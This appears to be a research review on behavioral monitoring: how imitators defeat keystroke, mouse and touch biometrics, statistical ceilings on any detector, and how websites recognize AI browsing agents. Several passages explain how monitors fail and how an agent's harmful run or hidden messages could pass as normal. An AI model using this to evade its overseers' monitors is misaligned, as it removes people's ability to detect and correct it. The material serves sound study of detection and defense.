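The last row of the table shows how often the real user passed. Tan and colleagues point out that a perfect copy of the user's behavior would pass only about as often as the user does. Against the neural network on the office data, the best imitation passed 69% of the time and the real user about 70%, so a better imitation could gain almost nothing. On the game data, imitations passed much less often than the real user. This limit doesn't apply to forgeries shaped to a matching substitute, because they are designed to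 match whatever the monitor accepts, whether or not it looks like the user. In three of the four cases, they passed more often than the user did.

It is harder to tell how much imitation helped, because Tan and colleagues do not give the acceptance rate for ordinary impostors at the same thresholds. The monitors rejected real users more often than their EERs, so they probably accepted ordinary impostors less often than their EERs. If so, imitation raised the acceptance rate from under 13% to as much as 69% for the neural network on the office data. The rise was much smaller for the support vector machine on the game data, from under 24% to 39%.

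Forgeries made to fool one type of monitor often failed against the other. Those that passed the support vector machine 92% of the time passed the neural network only 40% of the time. Tan and colleagues suggest switching between monitors at random and watching for users whom one monitor passes and the other flags.

That protection may be limited to forgeries aimed at a particular model. *SCRAP* (2020), an earlier paper by the group that did the mouse and keyboard comparison, tested forgeries based on knowledge of mouse behavior rather than a model's weaknesses. These forgeries transferred better between types of model and were harder to defend against.

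Few other mouse studies test informed imitators. The survey covers 123 papers on mouse dynamics, and its section on spoofing lists six. Only three of those test generated or reused movements: the study by Tan and colleagues, the comparison with keyboards, and an earlier simulation study. The other three cover a visualization tool, intrusion detection, and a monitor whose attackers had practiced with the interface. The survey selected papers partly by citations and will have missed some, but even with a generous allowance for those, studies of informed imitators would be a small minority. When an article on mouse dynamics reports a low error rate, the impostors were almost certainly not trying to imitate the user.

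### People who imitate touch

The evidence on touchscreens is stronger in one respect, because real people did the imitating. For *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes*, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2016) collected about 35,000 swipes from 55 phone users. They then recruited 32 people to imitate some of those users and paid them a bonus for success. Each imitator had eight targets, making 256 imitator-target pairs.

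Three published monitors each accepted or rejected an attempt after eight swipes. The researchers set all three to reject 20% of the owner's attempts. At that setting, the monitors accepted 0.4%, 4% and 0.2% of ordinary impostors, so they looked secure on the usual test.

In half of the pairs, the imitator only watched video of the target using the phone. These imitators got past the monitor in 84% of attacks, and 90% of those who succeeded had watched for two minutes or less. In the other half, the imitator practiced with feedback based on the target's recorded swipes, and 86% of attacks succeeded. The difference between watching and practicing was not statistically significant for any of the three monitors.

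An attack counted as a success if the imitator passed once, and imitators could try again after a failure. This makes the rates somewhat higher than an ordinary false acceptance rate, but retries explain only a small part of the result. About 73% of the successful video watchers and 85% of the successful trainees passed on their first try, or roughly 61% and 73% of all attacks, which is still far above 4%.

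The setting also favored the imitators in other ways. They used the same model of phone as the target, did the same kind of task, and swiped in one direction at a time. Someone reading a stranger's messages might only need to swipe in one direction, but an hour of continuous monitoring would leave more chances for a lapse to be detected. However, in a follow-up with ten people, a week's delay between watching and attacking made little difference. Another ten people knew only that the monitor checked their touches and how they held the phone, and they still succeeded in 50% to 80% of attacks, depending on the monitor.

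Imitators with only population statistics have had more mixed results on touchscreens. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel describe a 2013 experiment by Serwadda and Phoha in which a robot swiped like a typical user. It raised the equal error rate from 5% to 50%, but failed against up to 40% of the targets because their behavior was too distinctive. A 2016 sequel compared attacks based on population statistics with attacks based on data about the target (abstract in Schneier on Security, *Hacking Gesture-Based Security*). Overall, the average false acceptance rate across seven verification algorithms increased up to fivefold (Sophos News, 2016).

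Other evidence suggests that touch monitors can be hard to deceive. *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines the phone's motion with the pattern a finger makes on the touchscreen, which depends partly on the finger's shape. In a study with 38 participants, the monitor accepted fewer than 0.90% of attempts by people imitating the user. It did equally well against artificial fingers and against attackers who used an unconscious victim's own finger.

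The developers tested their own system, so independent results could be worse. The idea is plausible because a person can learn someone else's rhythm but cannot change their own finger to match. However, the system adds a physical check to a behavioral one, and all the attacks that Ling and colleagues describe put a real or artificial finger on the screen, so the result gives little reassurance about software that supplies false sensor readings. *ActReal* (2026) reports that imitated touch and motion passed six detectors in 77.5% of events on average, though less often when a detector judged both signals together or over a whole session.

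### What this changes about the keystroke results

The touch experiment suggests that more people could imitate another user than the keystroke experiments suggested. Tey and colleagues got their 99% acceptance rate for typing from 14 selected people who could practice for up to two hours. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel used all 32 of their recruits to imitate swiping and found no significant differences in skill among them. Swiping may be easier to copy than typing because it involves one finger and a few repeated gestures.

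The results for the three touch monitors also weaken the case for motion sensors. The monitor that relied most on the phone's motion had the lowest false acceptance rate for ordinary impostors, 0.2%, but the highest for imitators, 92% after they watched video. Motion depends partly on how someone holds the phone, which an onlooker can see. In the phone-typing study by Stanciu and colleagues, adding motion data protected some monitors almost completely, but the forger had no data on the target. With only three touch monitors, the ranking could be due to chance, though a similar reversal appeared among Stanciu's rhythm-only detectors.

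Stricter thresholds helped as little for touch as they had for typing. When Khan, Hengartner and Vogel replayed the attacks against monitors set to reject the owner 35% of the time instead of 20%, the attackers' success rate fell only from 84% to 77% for video watchers and from 86% to 83% for trainees.

The mouse results are more ambiguous. Monitors accepted 26% to 43% of forgeries on the trading-game data, a lower rate than in much of the keystroke record, and Tan and colleagues infer that behavior is harder to forge than a fingerprint when the attacker has no access to the monitor. But the same monitors rejected 30% to 48% of the real users' movements. A monitor that rejects its own user that often will also reject many forgeries, even if it is poor at telling the two apart. The newer networks that Li and colleagues tested make far fewer errors and might resist imitation better, but the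 researchers did not test that.

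## Can any monitor detect an imitator who copies normal behavior well enough?

No monitor can detect a perfect copy of normal behavior, because there is no difference to detect. An imperfect copy is detectable in principle, but a monitor may have to watch for a long time. The forgery experiments don't show how long, because each tested only particular detectors, and a forgery that fools 16 detectors might fail against a seventeenth. Statistical theory gives limits that hold for every possible detector.

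### The ceiling on any monitor

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two kinds of behavior are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. Identical behaviors have a TV of 0, and behaviors that never overlap have a TV of 1. If behavior falls into categories, with p for the share of normal behavior in each category and q for the share of imitated behavior, then

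TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Suppose a monitor sees a single pause between two actions and sorts it by length. With invented figures:

| Length of pause | Normal | Imitated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| 3 to 10 seconds | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Over 10 seconds | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 20 points, and half of that gives a TV of 0.1.

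An alarm is an event like any other, so its probability can differ between the two behaviors by at most TV. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal behavior that the monitor flags (the FRR), and the detection rate is the share of imitations that it flags (100% minus the FAR). So at any threshold,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV

In the example, a monitor that flags every pause under 3 seconds detects 70% of imitations but also flags 60% of normal activity. No rule can make the gap between these two rates larger than 10 percentage points, so if the company tolerates a false alarm rate of only 1%, the monitor can detect at most 11% of imitations.

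Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit on AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, both of which run from 0 to 1. The highest possible detection rate is the false-alarm rate plus TV, until it reaches 1 at a false-alarm rate of 1 − TV. The area above this limit is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. For a TV of 0.1, the triangle has an area of 0.9²/2 = 0.405, so the AUC is at most 1 − 0.405 = 0.595.

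The last column of the next table uses a related formula, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains for AI-written text. When the two sources are equally common, the best possible detector is wrong ½ × (1 − TV) of the time.

| TV | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest AUC | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.549 | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.680 | 40% |
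| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 | 25% |
| 0.89 | 90% | 0.994 | 5.5% |

Sadasivan and colleagues use the last case to show how hard it is to detect imitations with few false alarms. A monitor can detect 90% of imitations with a 1% false-alarm rate only if normal and imitated behavior hardly overlap.

Many monitors can't reach even these ceilings. In the pause example, a monitor limited to 1% false alarms does best by flagging one in twenty of the shortest pauses, which detects 1.25% of imitations. It could reach 11% only if the imitator did something one time in ten that normal users never do. Two imitations with the same TV can therefore differ greatly in how easily a monitor limited to few false alarms detects them.

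The inequality also means that the gap between a detector's two rates gives a minimum for TV. In the most extreme result from Rahman, Balagani and Phoha, the verifier rejected 96.5% of the user's own typing but only 3.5% of the forgeries. This gap of 93 percentage points is in the wrong direction, but it still puts TV at 0.93 or more. The forgeries were therefore far from a perfect copy, and a second check built to detect the same difference could have caught nearly all of them.

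Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a detector's failure doesn't set an upper limit on TV, because the detector may be a poor one. For example, a network that Choudhary and colleagues trained without examples of AI agents missed many agents, but one trained with such examples missed none.

### How evidence accumulates

A monitor usually sees more than one action. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that there is no general way to calculate the TV of a whole session from the TVs of its separate actions, even approximately. Statisticians instead use a measure of overlap called the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For each category, they multiply the normal share by the imitated share and take the square root, then add up the results. Identical behaviors have an overlap of 1, and the pauses in the example have an overlap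 of about 0.992.

Overlap multiplies across independent actions, a standard result that appears in lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. If each action has an overlap of 0.99, a session of 500 actions has an overlap of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. TV is always at least 1 minus the overlap, so the session's TV is at least 0.993. At the best threshold, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed imitators add up to 1 − TV, which is at most 0.007 here.

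| Independent actions, each with overlap 0.99 | TV is at least | False alarms plus misses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.395 | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0.634 | 36.6% |
| 200 | 0.866 | 13.4% |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.7% |

A monitor can thus be almost certain to detect an imitator over a session even when each action is nearly undetectable on its own. The number of actions it needs is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − overlap), according to *A Tight Composition Theorem for the Randomized Query Complexity of Partial Functions* (2020). For the pauses, that is about 130 actions. An imitator who matches normal users, except for doing something they never do one time in ten, also has a TV of 0.1 per action, but the overlap is lower, about 0.95, so the monitor needs only about 20 actions. These figures are orders of magnitude, since the exact number depends on the error rate the company will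 accept.

The calculation assumes that actions are independent, but real ones rarely are. A tired person types slowly all afternoon, so 500 of their keystrokes provide much less evidence than 500 independent ones would. In an extreme case, where actions come in blocks of 50 identical ones, a session of 500 contains only 10 independent pieces of evidence, and the guaranteed TV drops from 0.993 to 0.096.

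Dependence between actions can also help a monitor. For example, suppose normal activity is a string of bits that is random except that the number of ones is always even. A monitor that checks the bits one at a time can't detect an imitation with an odd number of ones, but a monitor that counts the ones always will. Multiplying the overlaps of single actions would miss this difference.

A small difference also has to persist across many actions to be detectable. If only five of the 500 actions have an overlap of 0.99 and the rest match normal behavior exactly, the session's overlap is 0.95. This matters most when an operator monitors its own agents, because a harmful run may consist almost entirely of ordinary work. But the few actions that differ may differ a great deal, and then a handful can be enough to detect the run.

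Finally, the calculation assumes a detector that knows exactly how often normal users and imitators produce each behavior. No real monitor knows either.

### The same dispute over AI-written text

In 2023, researchers argued over these two results while debating whether AI-written text could be reliably detected. Sadasivan and colleagues expected better language models to write more like people. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text would then shrink, and even the best detector would eventually do little better than guessing.

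The paper acknowledges that estimating the total variation distance between real bodies of text is extremely hard. Its main evidence from real text comes from GPT-2, an early family of language models. It sorts GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compares sequences of groups instead of words. The larger models came closer to the human text at every length tested. This supports the argument only weakly, because grouping words can hide differences but can't create them, so the full texts may have stayed further apart than the groups suggest.

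Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detectors often have more than one text to judge, such as hundreds of posts from a suspected bot account. They showed that the number of independent samples a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. A TV of 0.1 requires roughly 100 samples, and a TV of 0.01 roughly 10,000. They also showed that a detector needs more samples when the samples are related, such as sentences on the same topic.

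Their experiments also support this conclusion, though some of the figures look too high. On news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, the estimated AUC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. With only 500 human passages from each source, few six-word sequences would appear twice, so two samples of human writing would probably look almost as different from each other as human and machine writing.

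In another test, judging two passages together instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something besides the second passage probably helped. Detectors built by other developers provide more convincing evidence. Their AUCs rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the texts got longer. Accuracy also improved with length on text that software had reworded, although rewording lowered it by about 15%.

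A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), describes the reply as correcting an overly pessimistic result. Schnell sees no contradiction between the reply and that result, which seems right. The ceiling on detection applies to a whole session as well as to a single action, but the total variation distance may be much larger for the session. More evidence never makes the best possible detector worse, but Schnell notes that it guarantees errors fall to zero only under further assumptions about how the two sources differ.

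The remaining disagreement is about quantities. If better imitation cuts the total variation distance per action to a tenth, a monitor may need a hundred times as many actions to detect the imitator. An operator with months of logs might have that many, but a monitor on a login page won't.

### What holds imitators back

Someone hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one faces much the same problem as an imitator, since both must produce something an observer takes for normal. In Cachin's model, the distance between innocent and altered messages is their relative entropy, in bits. At zero bits, examining a message doesn't help the observer tell which kind it is. At 0.1 bits, an observer who never raises a false alarm misses at least 2⁻⁰·¹, or 93%, of altered messages.

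Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, just as overlap multiplies. At 0.1 bits per message, the total after 50 messages is 5 bits, and the guaranteed share of misses falls to 2⁻⁵, about 3%. An imitator can stay protected from detection through a long session only if each action differs extremely little from normal behavior, which requires very accurate knowledge of that behavior.

An imitator has to learn what normal behavior looks like from a limited amount of data. In *Sample Amplification*, Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) proved how much an imitator can enlarge a set of genuine samples without being detected by a checker that knows the true distribution but has not seen the original samples. If each sample takes one of k possible values, an imitator with n genuine samples can produce a set of about n + n/√k samples that passes as genuine. With 10,000 possible values, that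 is roughly 1% more than it started with, up to a constant factor. If the checker has also seen the original samples, the imitator has to learn the distribution itself, which takes on the order of k samples.

That limit holds for the hardest distributions, where knowing how often one value occurs reveals almost nothing about how often the others do. Typing is more regular, so an imitator may need less data. Real monitors are also much weaker than the ideal checker. Rahman, Balagani and Phoha needed only 20 to 100 recorded keystrokes to deceive the verifiers they tested. Limited data would hinder imitators much more if monitors were closer to the ideal.

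The imitator also has a task to finish, which may limit how much it can change its behavior. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) studies an adversary with a limit on its average change. It defines a security margin as the largest average change per observation at which a detector can still tell the two sources apart with errors that shrink exponentially as data accumulate. An adversary that can't exceed this margin remains detectable, given enough data.

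Some tasks limit how closely an imitator can copy normal behavior. A program that tests thousands of stolen passwords has to make thousands of login attempts, while a customer makes a few, so a monitor that counts attempts could detect the difference even if each attempt looks natural. Other tasks impose hardly any limit, because what the imitator wants to do is close to what ordinary users do.

### What holds monitors back

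A website has many users who behave differently, and the company running it often doesn't know which of them it is watching. Garland studied this problem for universities that check essays for AI writing, and the same mathematics applies to behavior. Suppose the company promises that no user will face a false-alarm rate above 1%, and an imitator's behavior is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of one unusual user's. The monitor can then detect at most 6% of the imitator's attempts, because it can flag the imitator at a rate at most 5 percentage points higher than it flags that user.

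Averaging over users relaxes the limit but doesn't remove it. In another of Garland's invented examples, 10% of users are within 0.05 of the imitation. A detector that catches 80% of imitations must then flag at least 7.5% of all normal users. Garland stresses that this limit comes from differences among users and would remain even if imitation never improved.

Schnell describes a 2023 case in which seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped to write them. The detectors apparently treated predictable wording, which people often use when writing in a second language, as a sign of AI. Another group built detectors for essays from one standardized exam and reported almost perfect accuracy, with no sign of bias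 against non-native speakers. A monitor can be much more accurate when it is built for a specific population and task.

Garland's limits apply to a monitor that evaluates one sample from an unknown person. Enrollment relaxes them by giving the monitor a record of the user's normal behavior. But the record goes out of date as the user's behavior changes, as it did within weeks in the password study by Parkinson, Khan and colleagues. A monitor that accumulates evidence over months could then flag the real user as an impostor, because small changes in behavior add up across actions just as small flaws in an imitation do.

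Real detectors also use evidence imperfectly. Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, but one of the phone detectors that Stanciu, Spolaor and colleagues tested became easier to deceive when it used typing rhythm as well as motion.

An operator watching its own agents comes closer than a website watching unknown visitors to the conditions under which evidence accumulates. The operator can run the same agent many times to learn what is normal, and it can keep complete records of long sessions. But its agents get varied assignments, and their behavior may change with each new model, so it has to keep relearning what is normal. A website that sees a visitor for two minutes has much less data, so the ceiling on detection from a short observation is a better guide to how well its monitor can do.

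## How well can today's AI browsing agents be recognized by their behavior?

AI browsing agents that don't try to hide are easy to recognize, as long as the classifier was trained on the same agents doing the same kinds of task. They click, type and scroll in ways that people don't. It is less clear how well a classifier works on unfamiliar tasks, new agents or new versions of familiar ones.

### From a decision to a click

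An AI browsing agent works in a loop. Its software shows a language model the current page, the model chooses an action, such as clicking the search button, and the software carries it out and shows the model the result. Wang and colleagues explain that the software sends these actions to the browser through automation interfaces. Because nobody is moving a mouse, the page receives only the events that the software's command generates.

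When a person moves a mouse to click something, the pointer passes through a series of positions on the way. The seven agents Wang and colleagues tested produced only a single movement event, at the spot they were about to click, followed immediately by the press and release, so the pointer jumped from one target to the next.

Agents also enter text differently from people. Some press and release a key for each character, but much faster than a person would. Others paste the whole text or change the contents of the field directly, so the page registers a filled field without any typing. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, normally changes the field directly. In one task, Wang and colleagues told every agent to type its answer instead of pasting it. Only Claude changed its method, and it then held each key for less than a millisecond on average.

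How an agent scrolls depends partly on how it reads the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that read a page's underlying code from agents that look at screenshots. The code can include buttons that are still off the screen, while an agent working from screenshots has to scroll to find them. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues saw some agents jump straight to the element they wanted and others scroll down the page in short steps.

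The model also needs time to choose each action. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, had people, simple scripts and agents do the same shopping tasks. The median visit lasted 39 seconds for people, 44 for agents and 4 for scripts, so an agent's visit looks human if a site checks only its length. But agents typically left 3.2 seconds between requests to the server, and people 0.6 seconds. Since the people's visits were nearly as long, their requests must have come in bursts separated by long pauses, while the agents' requests were more evenly spaced.

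Choudhary and colleagues attribute the difference between people and agents to the way automation software generates events, not to the model's reasoning. If they are right, a company could remove much of the difference by updating its agent's automation software, without changing the model.

### Seven agents and 56 students

For FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards, and summarizing a forum discussion in a reply. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew which visitor produced each record.

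One study tested OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split evenly among the study's tasks. The human data came from 56 undergraduates, who used their own computers and produced 546 records.

The researchers computed 418 browser features and 50 behavioral features from each visit. The browser features describe the visitor's software and machine, including screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The behavioral features cover typing, scrolling and mouse use. The researchers trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on 80% of the records, then used it to label the remaining 20%.

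Wang and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. For an agent such as Comet, F1 combines the share of visits labeled "Comet" that came from Comet with the share of Comet's visits that got that label. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behavior | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. Atlas ran only on that Mac, so the classifier learned to label all three as Atlas there. It did not confuse agents with people, but Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud. An agent that runs in a customer's browser could have the same browser features as the customer,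 so the site would need behavior to tell them apart.

The next table shows how each visitor entered text, with average times in milliseconds and standard deviations in brackets. The gap is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next.

| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Hold time | Gap between keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Keystrokes | 97.5 (27.1) | 120.4 (78.7) |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 52.9 (0.5) | 1.4 (0.2) |
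| Skyvern | Keystrokes, but only for the last 20 characters of a long text | 11.3 (0.6) | 9.5 (0.8) |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 10.2 (0.9) | 5.3 (0.2) |
| Claude | Direct change; keystrokes when told to type | 0.9 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.2) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Paste, with a keyboard shortcut | 66.6 (34.5) | None |
| Comet | Paste; on Windows, a shortcut first selects the old text | 3.0 (1.7) | None |
| Atlas | Paste | None | None |

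Average key hold times alone would not always distinguish agents from people. Manus holds keys for about half as long as the average student, and an unusually quick typist might come close to that. But Manus's hold times vary by only half a millisecond, less than any student's. ChatGPT Agent's hold times vary more than people's because its paste shortcut uses two keys, and the first key it presses is the last it releases.

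The most useful feature for the classifier that used both sets was whether the visitor pasted anything, followed by how much the curvature of the pointer's path varied. Pasting may be a less useful signal on a real website than in the experiment, because people often let a browser or password manager fill in their details, which also produces text without typing. Students entering placeholder details for a fictional flight may have had less reason to use autofill.

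Agents also show some behavior that seems typically human. Skyvern and Manus used the delete key about as often as the students did, even though agents make few typing errors. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one, perhaps because the model had produced several versions. Manus pressed delete before it started filling in a field.

The timings also depend on more than the agent's code. Browser Use's code sets a very short hold for each key and a long gap between keys, but the website measured holds that were longer than the gaps. Wang and colleagues think the browser delays the events and then processes them in batches. The same agent might therefore produce different timings on a slower computer.

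### New tasks, new people and new agents

An F1 of 0.9994 is probably too optimistic for a real website, partly because of how the researchers divided the data. The 56 students contributed almost ten records each, so with a random split, nearly every student in the test data would also appear in the training data, and the classifier could learn those students' habits. The agents' test visits also came from the same few machines as their training visits. Undergraduates don't represent everyone who uses the web, either. People who have a tremor, or who navigate by keyboard because they can't use a mouse, may behave quite differently from these students.

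Wang and colleagues checked one of these problems by training on two tasks and testing on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behavior | F1, behavior and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum reply | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Behavior alone did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Scores fell little when behavior was combined with browser features, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these features make recognition more robust. They may be right, but the browser features came from the same machines as before, so this test did not try them on anything new. The combined classifier may partly have recognized the researchers' computers, a problem that probably also inflated some of the mouse-dynamics results.

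But the drop in the behavioral scores may exaggerate the problem for a site that only needs to tell whether a visitor is human. The F1 scores count every confusion between two agents as an error, and mistaking Comet for Atlas doesn't matter for that purpose. The missing pointer movement should be noticeable on any page with something to click.

The experiment by Xu and Li supports this more favorable reading. They tested their classifiers on a task left out of training and on different people, with eight participants for training and four for testing. The four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best one labeled all 600 test visits correctly. The only errors were between scripts and agents, so no classifier mistook a person for a program or the reverse.

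This is a fairer test of whether recognition carries over to new people, but it is small. The test data contained only 24 human visits, six from each of four people. Even if those visits were independent, an error rate as high as 12% could produce no errors among them, and repeat visits from four people provide less evidence than visits from 24 separate people would. The three tasks were also more alike than those in FP-Agent, because all three involved shopping on the same site.

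Neither experiment tested an agent that was missing from the classifier's training data. FP-Agent has to label each visit as one of its seven agents or as a person, so it would mislabel an eighth agent. If the new agent's pointer also jumped from target to target, the classifier might label it as one of the seven agents rather than as a person. But that is a guess, and the networks that Choudhary and colleagues trained without any agent data missed many agents.

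A site that could recognize the few most popular agents would, for now, recognize most agent traffic. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reports that Comet accounted for 47.1% of the agent traffic it observed in July 2026, Claude for 24% and Atlas for 15.5%. All three are among the seven agents covered in FP-Agent. However, HUMAN Security can only count the agents it recognizes, so its shares leave out any others. It also says Atlas will soon be discontinued, so the agents a site needs to recognize can change within months.

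Recognizing an agent also takes time. When Wang and colleagues gave the classifier only the first part of each visit, its accuracy from behavior alone kept improving for about three minutes, and most of the agents had finished their task by then. Adding browser features cut the time to about one minute. A site that wants to stop an unwanted purchase may therefore have to act before its monitor reaches its best accuracy.

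### How much a site can tell from the first request

A site might not need to watch behavior if browser features are available as soon as the page loads. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* with six agents, several automation tools that don't use a language model, and human visits. The test used the visitor's internet address, how its software set up the encrypted connection, and its browser features, but no typing, scrolling or mouse data.

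| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% |
| Setup of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser features | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

The browser features did better here than in FP-Agent, where they reached an F1 of only 0.82. The reason is unclear because the two studies tested different agents and collected different features. Cloud-based agents were especially easy to identify because each company uses its own standard setup. For example, both research groups found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and the same unusual screen size.

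Agents on a user's own computer were harder to recognize from network information, since they share the user's connection. Fayolle and colleagues ran these agents on two Linux laptops and made the human visits from the same machines, so the classifier could not separate people from agents just by recognizing the machine. However, two Linux laptops represent little of the variety of computers that real customers use, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

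Kang and colleagues found that network features were more useful at the start of a visit, before the visitor had done much, and that behavior helped later. After three requests, their classifier had an F1 above 0.6, which might be enough to justify watching a visitor more closely but not turning them away.

### Does the site recognize the model or the software around it?

Researchers often call the software around an agent's language model a framework or harness. Two studies tried to separate its marks from the model's.

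Kang and colleagues tried to identify the framework an agent runs on. They tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) with the same language model, and three agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with those companies' own models. Each agent made 30 runs through a set of test pages. A simple decision tree that combined request timing, connection setup, request headers and behavior identified all six agents, as well as people and traditional web crawlers, with 100% accuracy.

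The sample was small, and some of the differences may come from where the agents ran. For instance, one of the connection features probably reflects the host computer's processor type. Still, the three frameworks behaved differently even though they used the same model, which is good evidence that the framework itself affects behavior. Behavior also distinguished the three companies' agents, whose network traces were almost identical.

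Such marks can go out of date quickly. In FP-Agent, Skyvern pressed keys and ChatGPT Agent pasted its text. In the later study by Kang and colleagues, Skyvern pressed almost no keys, while ChatGPT's agent typed character by character. A classifier that had learned from the first study to tell these agents apart by whether they typed or pasted would have mistaken each for the other in the second. The studies used different versions, models and pages, so this is not a controlled comparison.

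In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model was behind an agent. They ran 14 models through the same harness on search tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, and recorded only the actions and their timing. Their classifier's F1 scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96 and were above 0.7 for most of them, while guessing would give about 0.07. Much of the identifying information was in the pauses, such as how long a model took before its first action and how much the time between actions varied.

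However, the classifier's performance fell almost to chance when it was trained on one harness and tested on another. Training on both harnesses brought the F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. So the classifier had learned to recognize pairs of model and harness, not a style that a model keeps across harnesses. This is compatible with the claim by Choudhary and colleagues, because the way the software generates events may be enough to show that a visitor isn't human, while the pauses and choices within one harness show which model is in use.

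Lugoloobi and colleagues also left one model out of the training data at a time and measured how well the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.6 for most models, and the highest was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest score of any model when it was in the training data. When it was left out, its AUC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models it was trained on. A high score on known agents is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier will flag a new one.

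Lugoloobi and colleagues treat this kind of recognition mainly as a security risk, because the owner of a malicious page who knows which model is visiting can choose an attack that works on that model. They found that about a third of their data was enough to train a strong classifier, and that retraining one on a new model takes seconds once the data have been collected.

### What websites use

Few large websites seemed to check behavior closely at the start of 2026. In a February workshop paper, *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Bara, Tariq and Hengartner searched the 20,000 most popular sites for scripts that collect typing or mouse data for behavioral biometrics. They used a modified browser to trace whether scripts sent this data to a server, and then a classifier to exclude ordinary analytics tools. They found behavioral biometrics on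 at least 0.31% of the sites (62) and possibly as many as 0.50% (100). Bank login pages used them significantly more often.

Other common defenses often let agents through. When Wang and colleagues put their test site behind Cloudflare's free bot controls, only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because of that identification rather than its behavior. FP-Agent recognized all seven agents, but the comparison favors it because it was trained on those same agents on the same site, while the free controls mainly target known crawlers and assistants. Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defenses, including puzzles meant to keep programs out. Two agents got past all of them, though the researchers' own classifier could identify both.

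In July 2026, Cloudflare launched a behavioral monitor for its business customers. *Introducing Precursor* (Elmore and Wolters) describes a script that Cloudflare adds to a customer's pages. The script records pointer movement, keyboard timing, which field is active and whether the page is visible. It sends these data to Cloudflare at regular intervals, and a set of programs checks them against one another. For example, key presses when no text field is active would be suspicious. The results contribute to a score that estimates how likely the visitor is to be automated.

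Precursor accumulates evidence over a whole visit, so reloading the page does not reset it. Cloudflare argues that a program can look human briefly but not easily for long, because human movement reflects wrist rotation, small tremors and reaction time. This is plausible and consistent with the statistical argument that small differences add up over many actions. But the announcement gives no error rates, and its main example is a mouse automation program that moves in perfectly straight lines, which is much easier to detect than a careful imitation. Cloudflare says that Precursor records typing rhythm but not which keys are pressed, and that it does not link the data to user accounts.

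Akamai, another company that delivers and protects websites, tries to recognize agents from the little mouse data they produce. It reasons that a single mouse event reveals little about who produced it but the pattern of several can reveal a lot, so it trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on sequences of mouse events. Akamai says the model can learn to separate agents from people even when the sequences are short. The company often saw gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse events, close to the 3.2 seconds between requests that Xu and Li measured in their agents.

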